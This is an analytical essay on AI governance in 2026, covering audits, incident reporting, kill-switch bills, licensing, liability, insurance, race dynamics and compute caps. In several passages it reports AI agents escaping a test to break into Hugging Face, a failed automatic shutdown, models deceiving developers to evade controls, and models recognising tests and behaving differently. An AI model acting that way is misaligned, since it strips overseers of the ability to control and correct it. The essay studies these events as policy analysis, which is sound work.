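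The institutions overseeing AI were weak. In January Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the American testing institute. OpenAI took in that much roughly every three hours in the second quarter. The AI Office has legal powers, but only in Europe, and AI still has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Politics was the biggest obstacle to a federal law. Concern crossed party lines, but the parties did not agree on what to do, and Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Senators had also not settled on a single proposal. In mid-September, they were promoting an emergency shutdown bill, a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill, with no vote scheduled on any of them (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

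Much of the government action in 2026 also began before the breach. The testing agreements, the executive order and the export controls all date from May or June, and the EU had passed its law two years earlier. The White House was already reviewing a proposal for an industry body to set standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Every government action that delayed or withdrew a model came before July. Since then, authorities have mostly required companies to keep records, hand over information or answer questions.

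### Did the warnings work?

There is a good case that the warnings of 2026 had an effect. Mythos harmed nobody, but it led an administration that had opposed safety tests to arrange them and to force a company to withdraw its products. The breach drew Republican prosecutors, senators from both parties and European regulators into the same dispute, although it did little damage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not produce regulation by itself, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments". If he is right, warnings have a cumulative effect, so it is a mistake to judge each one by the law that follows it.

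Sceptics can answer that governments open inquiries and make promises when they don't want to legislate. The strongest American measure was temporary and wasn't based on a published standard, so officials could drop the approach as easily as they adopted it. Congress had also investigated technology companies before without passing much legislation. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and Congress did little to follow up.

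Both readings are partly right. The warnings quickly changed how officials used their existing powers, but had not yet led to new powers for American officials. After only a few months, it is too early to call that a failure. If Congress took as long after the breach as it did with the 1938 drug law or the Oil Pollution Act, it would pass an AI law in March or December 2027. However, both of those laws followed visible deaths or damage. Supporters of an AI law have dozens of bills, but the president opposes regulation, and the breach was an accident whose main victim thanked the company responsible.

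## Duties on each developer: audits, reporting, licensing and liability

Most measures that governments adopted or debated in 2026 put duties on each AI developer separately. A developer might have to publish its safety plans, report accidents, admit auditors, keep a working off switch, wait for permission to release a model, or pay for the harm it causes. In the United States, the strictest of these duties had been proposed in bills but not enacted by early December.

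| Measure | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Four layers of internal and external control | Signed on 29 September; voluntary |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Published safety plans and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | Assessment and reduction of risks, backed by inspections and fines | Enforceable since 2 August; first investigations in preparation |
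| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | In House committees; revised text still to come |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut a system down on a federal order | In a House committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Security standards for companies that use AI agents | Introduced in the House in September; not passed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation and a narrow power to block models | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |
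| June executive order | Testing before release | In force; voluntary |
| Industry-run standards body | Rules written and enforced by the industry | Proposal only |

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

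1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the audit results. Trump called it "morally binding". It mainly gives companies a reputational reason to comply, since one that signed and then skipped an audit would look bad if anyone found out. The accord may also have a little legal force that its text doesn't mention, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice. But the commission would have to be willing to bring a case against companies the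 president has just praised.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies and don't always work. OpenAI signed during its second pause, nine days after its automatic shutdown had failed. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers are supposed to prevent this by getting warnings to someone with the power to act on them, but a board committee can only help if it is willing to overrule the executives.

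David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei called it only "a start", which seems more accurate to me. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that turning the four layers into law may make sense later. Until then, each company can leave whenever it likes, just as Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

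### Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law sets a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois added independent audits to this approach, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

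These laws penalize developers for hiding a problem or breaking a published plan, but not for having a weak plan, so a developer can comply by promising little and keeping its promise. Publishing the plans does seem to let customers, journalists and legislators compare rival developers, as supporters can argue, but the comparison restrains a developer only if someone with influence over it cares about the result.

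Reporting duties also depend on what counts as an incident. Under California's definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not qualify on that ground. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer could dispute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it causes death or injury. This broader definition might matter more than a shorter deadline because it includes incidents that harm nobody, which are the best kind to learn from.

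The sponsors of the three state laws don't think such laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called coordinated efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act, so they asked the developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, but said this would not replace government action.

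A company may fail to report a risk because its managers don't know about it or don't want to disclose it. Whistleblower protection helps in both cases by giving employees a safe way to go around their managers. California's law forbids developers to retaliate against employees who disclose catastrophic risks. A federal discussion draft from June contained a similar ban, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but none of the nine sections listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with whistleblowers.

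Employers have sometimes had powerful ways to keep staff quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, though Sam Altman said it had never taken any back. Letting employees report confidentially to a regulator largely answers the usual objection to whistleblower laws, which is that a mistaken or resentful employee could leak trade secrets. For this to work, the regulator needs staff who can tell a serious report from a grudge.

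### Europe's power to inspect and fine

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as well as impose fines. For a rich company, a restriction on sales is probably a bigger threat than a one-off fine, because losing the European market would reduce its revenue every month and lead customers to switch to rivals.

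The Act is much weaker on models that a company uses only internally. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the code of practice covers a model's whole life, including development before release. So the Act probably covers the training of a model that a developer later sells, but not a model that the developer never releases.

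The Commission would therefore have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that powered some of the agents at Hugging Face, than over the unreleased model that did most of the damage. It could also argue that a model attacking another company's servers is no longer a purely internal matter. I find that argument persuasive, but no court has ruled on it.

Critics often object that strict rules only make developers release their products elsewhere first. Meta kept some models out of Europe in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. If developers do this often, Europeans will get new models later, while developers keep training them at the same speed in the United States. Supporters of the Act can reply that few companies will give up a market of some 450 million people for long. The size of that market makes compliance likely, but it doesn't close the gap for internal models.

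### Independent audits

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal for audits. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan presented it in July, with four other House members. Its duties increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
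| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Give a licensed verifier continuous access |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. With this access, the developer would no longer be the only one who knows what its models do internally, which is the main appeal of audits. Under the June draft,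 according to ArcaMax, outside verification would have taken place only twice a year.

The bill's standard for acceptable mitigation is less reassuring, because it requires only that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring society $200 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, and the developer is likely to estimate both the benefits and the risk in ways that favour release.

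The record of audits in other industries is mixed. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. It approved Enron's accounts, which hid enormous debts. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat faced a similar conflict of interest, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

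That experiment is relevant to the AI bills. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire their own verifiers, although the government would license the verifiers and a congressional watchdog would report every year on their independence. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rule would prevent direct payment for a favorable report, but an evaluator could still expect to lose the contract after a harsh one. Assigning evaluators at random would remove much of that pressure, but neither proposal appears to include it.

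Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also objects that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December can't check in detail what an agent did in May if nobody saved its logs. In principle this is easy to fix, because a computer can log an agent's actions more completely than any accountant can record a company's decisions. It is harder to find enough auditors who understand frontier models and don't hope to work for the companies that train them.

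The bill has changed a good deal in response to criticism. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. The sponsors spent the next seven weeks consulting critics and supporters and narrowed the part that would override state laws, according to a Capitol Releases copy of an announcement from Trahan's office. The July version was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, and would still bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

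According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan published a new summary on 19 November in which the bill would keep more protective state laws, but no matching bill text has followed. Developers would prefer a single rule, and they have a point about the cost of complying with several. But if federal law barred stricter state rules, a weak compromise in Congress could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

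The FRONTIER Act must also compete with other bills for floor time. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, and none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Orders to stop

An audit may reveal a danger, but someone also needs the authority to act on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security that authority, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power.

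| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | After an incident has occurred | When a catastrophe is imminent |
| What they can restrict | Systems offered to customers | Development, release and internal use |
| How long an order lasts | No fixed limit | 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable |
| How a developer can object | Petition within 48 hours; appeal to a federal court | Expedited hearing, in which the government must justify the order |
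| Largest fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

OpenAI's revenue averaged about $74 million a day in the second quarter, so a fine of $20 million would equal 27% of one day's revenue. That would probably make a company obey, particularly since it would also have to explain its defiance to customers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that inspired it. The bill applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so that exemption might still apply. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that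 earn at least $500 million a year, which would exclude the unreleased model behind most of the attack. This is a serious flaw in a bill about loss of control, because developers give their newest and least understood models to their own staff first. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal systems and exempting only tests that stay contained.

A kill switch could also fail when someone tries to use it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the concern that models may learn to bypass one and notes that the government would still depend on the company's cooperation. The bill requires developers to maintain the ability to shut a system down, and officials would check that a developer had carried out a shutdown order, but it doesn't require regular drills. Because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, a yearly test in front of an inspector looks like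 an inexpensive improvement.

Businesses that rely on a model worry that using the switch would disrupt their work. A hospital that uses an AI system to schedule operations could suffer if the government turned the system off without notice. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem. The bill partly addresses it by directing officials to consider smaller steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The risk of disruption is also a reason to build the switch well before anyone needs it, because officials will become more reluctant to shut a model down as more services depend on it. That reluctance is one way passive loss of control could begin.

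Shutting down an agent also requires knowing where it is running. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, concerns the organisations that use agents. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the government's standards institute would have a year to write standards for keeping an inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but companies bidding for new federal contracts would be under pressure to follow them. The bill's supporters include cybersecurity companies, which could sell the tools it calls for. The bill would help investigators after an accident but do little to change developers' incentives.

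Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. The bigger differences are that, under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would only have to register and the government would have to prove its case in court before it could stop a model (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

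Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That could well be true, because officials can now use broad powers such as export controls. The FRONTIER Act has a similar drawback, because its own emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Like the draft, it would replace a loosely defined power with a clearer but narrower one.

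Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and didn't include everything the company wants in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. A request from the developer best known for supporting regulation could easily become the most that Congress considers.

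### Licensing, formal and informal

Licensing requires a developer to show that its model is safe enough before releasing or even training it, whereas emergency orders require officials to show that a model is dangerous. Licensing changes incentives more than disclosure does, because a developer that neglects safety research can't sell its model until it catches up. The 2025 bill from U.S. senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to licensing. Under the bill, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with its evaluation programme, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Senator Mark Warner proposed in July that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)).

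The president's June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Yet within weeks officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

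This informal system's one clear achievement is that it delayed models, which no American audit or disclosure law is known to have done. But a developer can't prepare for a test whose standard nobody has published, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The system also gives developers a reason to cultivate good relations with officials, which is a poor substitute for making their models safer. The White House has been openly hostile to Anthropic, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an order against the company was prompted by a dangerous model or a political quarrel.

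Formal licensing, with published criteria, deadlines and appeals, would fix much of this. Critics expect it to create queues, favour companies that can afford lawyers and help China catch up. A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay, though an understaffed agency might then approve models it hadn't properly examined. The objection that licensing favours established companies is harder to answer, because a new frontier developer would have to satisfy a regulator whose expertise came largely from that developer's older rivals.

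The industry-run body that the White House has been reviewing would avoid some of these problems. Its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes rules for the American stockbrokers who fund it, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a government commission must approve its rules. An AI version could pay higher salaries than a federal agency and update its standards faster. The regular meetings under the White House accord could grow into such a body, but Congress has not passed the law it would need to make membership compulsory. Without compulsory membership, its rules could be no stricter than the least cautious member would accept.

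### Liability when the harm exceeds the company

Liability lets the developer choose its precautions and makes it pay for the harm if they fail. In theory this works well, because the developer usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions are worth their cost. It works badly when the possible harm is much greater than the company could pay for.

In an invented example, a company worth $20 billion runs a system that could cause $1 trillion of harm, and chooses how much to spend on safety each year. The last two columns show the safety spending plus the expected harm, first for society and then for the company, which can lose at most its $20 billion.

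| Yearly spending on safety | Yearly chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $10 billion | $200 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $5.05 billion | $150 million |
| $500 million | 0.1% | $1.5 billion | $520 million |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | $2.5 billion | $2.01 billion |

The company does best by spending $50 million rather than the $500 million that would be best for society, which makes a disaster five times as likely. Raising the damages to $2 trillion would not change this, because the company is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it doesn't have the money to pay.

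The company would choose to spend $500 million if it had more than $112.5 billion to lose. The largest developers are now well above that threshold. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. So the standard argument that AI companies are too small to deter applies better to newcomers than to the current leaders.

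Even so, liability may deter the leaders too little. If a trillion-dollar company expects victims to win in court only one time in ten, its expected payment after the disaster is $100 billion, and it again does best by spending $50 million. Those odds may be realistic for a disaster whose cause is hard to trace. If the disaster would destroy the company's value anyway, the company would have nothing left to pay victims with.

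The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company had been running a much larger risk. The company would then pay before a disaster left it unable to. Making near misses expensive would encourage prevention, but it would also give companies another reason to hide them. Courts would also have no smaller accident to penalize if a system behaved well until it caused a disaster.

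Liability has one advantage in discouraging a race, which is that a court would make only the developer that caused a catastrophe pay for it. In Tan's model, a catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it, so the risk doesn't discourage either from going first. With the numbers in the earlier example, where the winner's prize is worth 100 and the chance of catastrophe is 30%, the leader would stop preferring to go first if it expected to owe more than 200 on top of its own losses. This would work only if the leader could still pay that much after the catastrophe and the courts still functioned.

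### When insurers would improve safety

Compulsory insurance could solve part of the problem with small companies. Suppose the company worth $20 billion must buy $150 billion of cover, and the insurer charges the expected payout. The premium would be $750 million a year if the company spent $50 million on safety, and $150 million if it spent $500 million. The company would save money by spending more on safety, because it would now pay every year for the risk of a remote disaster that its owners could otherwise mostly ignore.

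This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the company gains nothing from extra care and goes back to spending $50 million. For smaller accidents that the policy covers in full, the company may become more careless than it was without insurance, which economists call moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurance can improve safety and how it can fail to. Insurers can reduce risk by monitoring the companies they insure, making them bear part of each loss, refusing to cover careless ones and paying for safety research. They can also fail to reduce risk if they underprice it to win business or accept paperwork in place of real safety measures. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market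 already gives companies a reason to prevent accidents their customers notice.

For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. Such a mutual insurer wouldn't have to compete on price by lowering its standards. Each developer would also share the cost of a rival's accident, which would give it a reason to insist on the rival's safety. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his conditions would exclude many policies insurers might like to sell.

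The nuclear industry shows both the promise and the limits of mandatory liability insurance. American reactor operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a pool that brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a stake in the others' safety. But the law also caps the industry's liability at about that amount, so the public bears any further losses unless Congress decides otherwise. A trillion-dollar AI disaster would cost more than 60 times the $16 billion available.

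Insurers would also have to set a price for something that has never happened. Even if the average price was little better than a guess, they could still charge riskier developers more, such as one whose agents had escaped in a test. However, a mutual insurer would have to inspect its owners' most secret models, and might struggle to prevent their competitors from learning what it found. None of the federal bills described above would require developers to carry insurance.

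### Whether these duties would slow a race

Careful developers can still race. In Gan's model, the White House accord has no effect on the speed of development, because each lab still gains as much by getting ahead. A law requiring the accord's four layers would still let each lab choose its own pace.

Gan also calculates what would happen if every lab had to spend more of its computing power on safety:

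| Share of computing power for safety | Share that racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance when they coordinate their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety work is worth having, since it lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. But coordinating speed lowers it by 69 points without increasing the share of work devoted to safety. Racing labs also offset part of the benefit of safety work by speeding up, because an extra month of delay removes less danger once they know more about safety. If audits instead made each hour of safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% with the labs' speed unchanged, but only to 66% after they sped up in response.

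I suspect the model exaggerates this response. In the last row of the table, the labs use a quarter of their computing power for safety and the rest for capability research, which leaves nothing for customers. They can do this in the model because it doesn't count revenue earned along the way. Real companies with investors and large bills would have to take at least some of their safety computing power from research, so a safety quota might slow them a little.

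Duties on each developer can slow a race if meeting them takes time and nobody can skip them. A licence that required strong evidence of safety would hold back every developer without that evidence, including the leader. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplies Gan's starting figures, considers a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. It judges that this system would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If so, a binding cap on risk could achieve more than a large quota of safety research.

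Such a cap would have to cover internal use. If it applied only to releases, a developer could obey it and still use its newest model to build the next one, which is where the race matters most. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover that work, but only temporarily and only once a catastrophe was imminent. The Act's verifiers might help more by exposing secret leads, which make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

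## Limits that bind all developers at once

A developer that slows down alone leaves most of the shared hazard in place, but a common limit would bind its rivals too. Gan compares the two cases in the model of three racing labs. The last column of the table follows from Gan's formula for how a head start affects a lab's odds.

| Share of computing power the careful lab spends on capability research | Share its two rivals then spend | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three must | Careful lab's chance of the prize if it slows alone |
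|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27–30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. That is close to a one-third share, so restraint by a single lab does some good in this model. But a lab that cuts its research to 0.06% gives up almost all chance of the prize, and the world still faces a 57% risk. The rivals' reaction could also be worse than in the table. If the prize were worth less than half of the industry's value, a lab that slowed down slightly would cause the other two to speed up.

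The strictest limit would stretch the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, which few governments would accept. If they allowed a delay of at most 12 months, the best common limit would still lower the risk to 47%. If an unrestrained race carried a smaller risk of 25%, the best common limit would remove 21 percentage points instead of 69.

A joint promise by labs to go slowly would not be enough without someone to enforce it, because each lab would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed.

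### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing all the leading developers together. They didn't describe the tools or ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

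The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the first day, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, whose warnings made news in September, were both on the list. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

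Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He also notes that xAI was missing. Its absence matters more than the percentages, because a limit that left out one well-funded developer would give that developer the advantage the others had given up.

The signatories had different aims. Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

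According to Gan's table, one lab's pause would leave most of the danger in place. This partly answers the criticism that people who think AI is moving too fast could stop building it. But a lab can take some useful steps without its rivals' cooperation. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wants more openness about frontier training, internal use of models and the pace of progress, and OpenAI could publish all of that immediately.

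Critics also suspect self-interest. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing requires no sacrifice, and a limit that held everyone at today's speed would also protect today's leaders from newcomers. But a real slowdown would hurt those leaders too. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on the AI boom, and many signatories presumably own shares in their employers. Lobbying for a specific limit that cost them money would be a better sign that the companies are sincere.

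Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement far too mild. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a more than 90% chance, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in this way about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures. That seems reasonable for a statement whose main value is to show how many insiders are worried, but it leaves the difficult choices to whoever designs the limit.

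### Capping computing power

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity. They are therefore much easier to count than ideas, and most proposals for a common limit start with them.

The simplest cap sets a maximum number of operations for a training run. The FRONTIER Act already uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier developer, so a regulator could set the cap in the same unit. The data centre's operator could report the figure, and an inspector could check it against the number of chips, their speed and their power use. But a fixed cap weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. If they needed half as many operations each year for the same result, a developer could do eight times as much under the same cap after three years. The regulator would have to keep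 lowering the cap and would face new lobbying each time. A developer could also split a large project into several runs, each below the cap.

Gan's limit instead applies to the share of computing power that a lab spends on making its AI more capable. This leaves the lab free to serve customers and do safety research. An inspector would need to know what the chips were doing, which is much harder to measure than how many there are. Research that makes an agent more reliable could count as safety work or as capability work, so a lab would be tempted to relabel capability projects as safety work.

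A mild cap on research would add little delay. In Gan's model, labs that halve their research share from 50% to 25% take 22 months to get through the dangerous period instead of 18. The difference is small because their computing power doubles every six months and research has diminishing returns. Even a cap of 10% would stretch the period only to about 28 months. A government that wanted a long delay would therefore need a very strict cap, or a limit on new chips as well.

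### Pauses with a trigger

Developers could agree now to stop later if a test showed that a model was too dangerous. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal by AI governance researchers, each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and informs the others, who pause similar work. They resume once they have adequate precautions. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

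People who think the danger is small can accept such a deal because they expect the pause never to happen. A trigger could also help with the problem that ruined cooperation in the climate experiments, where groups avoided disaster only when they knew exactly where it began. Nobody knows at what capability people would lose control of AI, but developers can agree to stop at a particular test result. That limit would be partly arbitrary, and developers who crossed it would have to face a penalty, since crossing it might not cause a disaster.

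A developer that must stop work when its model fails a test has a reason to test late or gently, so a common auditor or a government institute would be a better judge. Even an honest auditor could miss the danger, because models now regularly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The developers would also have to agree in advance on the threshold for stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite positions on slowing down in August 2026, and each could defend its position because no common threshold existed.

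A pause may also delay AI development by less than the length of the pause. Suppose Gan's three labs stop all capability research for the first 12 months but keep adding computing power at the usual rate. By the end of the pause they have four times as much, and their research goes twice as fast. According to the model's equations, they finish about 23 months after the start instead of 18, a delay of only five months. The pause still helps, because safety researchers keep learning and begin the dangerous stages better prepared. But they have less time at each stage, so a longer pause would work better if it also covered the installation of new chips.

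### Catching secret work

A limit on all developers gives any that cheat a larger advantage, because their rivals are holding back. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), named after the type of chip most used to train AI, compares how eight proposed international agreements would check and enforce limits. According to the paper, one of the proposals lists up to a hundred separate policies. The methods compared include using satellite cameras to look for large buildings and the heat they give off.

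Satellite images could probably reveal a new data centre, but not whether it was training a frontier model or recommending videos. To check that, inspectors would need to go inside, or chips would need tamper-proof devices that recorded their workload. Both methods create a risk of espionage. An inspector who sees enough to recognise forbidden training may also see enough to copy it, and neither American companies nor the Chinese government would want that. Recording only the size and type of each job would reveal less, but a skilled cheat could then disguise one kind of job as another.

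Limits on chips also don't stop developers from improving their algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft agreement that would restrict research as well. Such a restriction seems hard to check because a researcher can have an idea anywhere, but the paper points out that testing an idea takes computing power and that few people can advance the frontier. Inspectors could concentrate on those people and on large experiments. If AI systems take over most of the research, there will be fewer people to watch or to blow the whistle, and control of the chips will matter even more.

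*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* finds perhaps the closest precedent in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases and counted missiles. But a thief or a dishonest official can copy a trained model onto a few disks, which no one can do with a missile. Rendall and colleagues also note that people are bad at estimating what an AI system can do. The precedent is therefore most useful for limits on chips.

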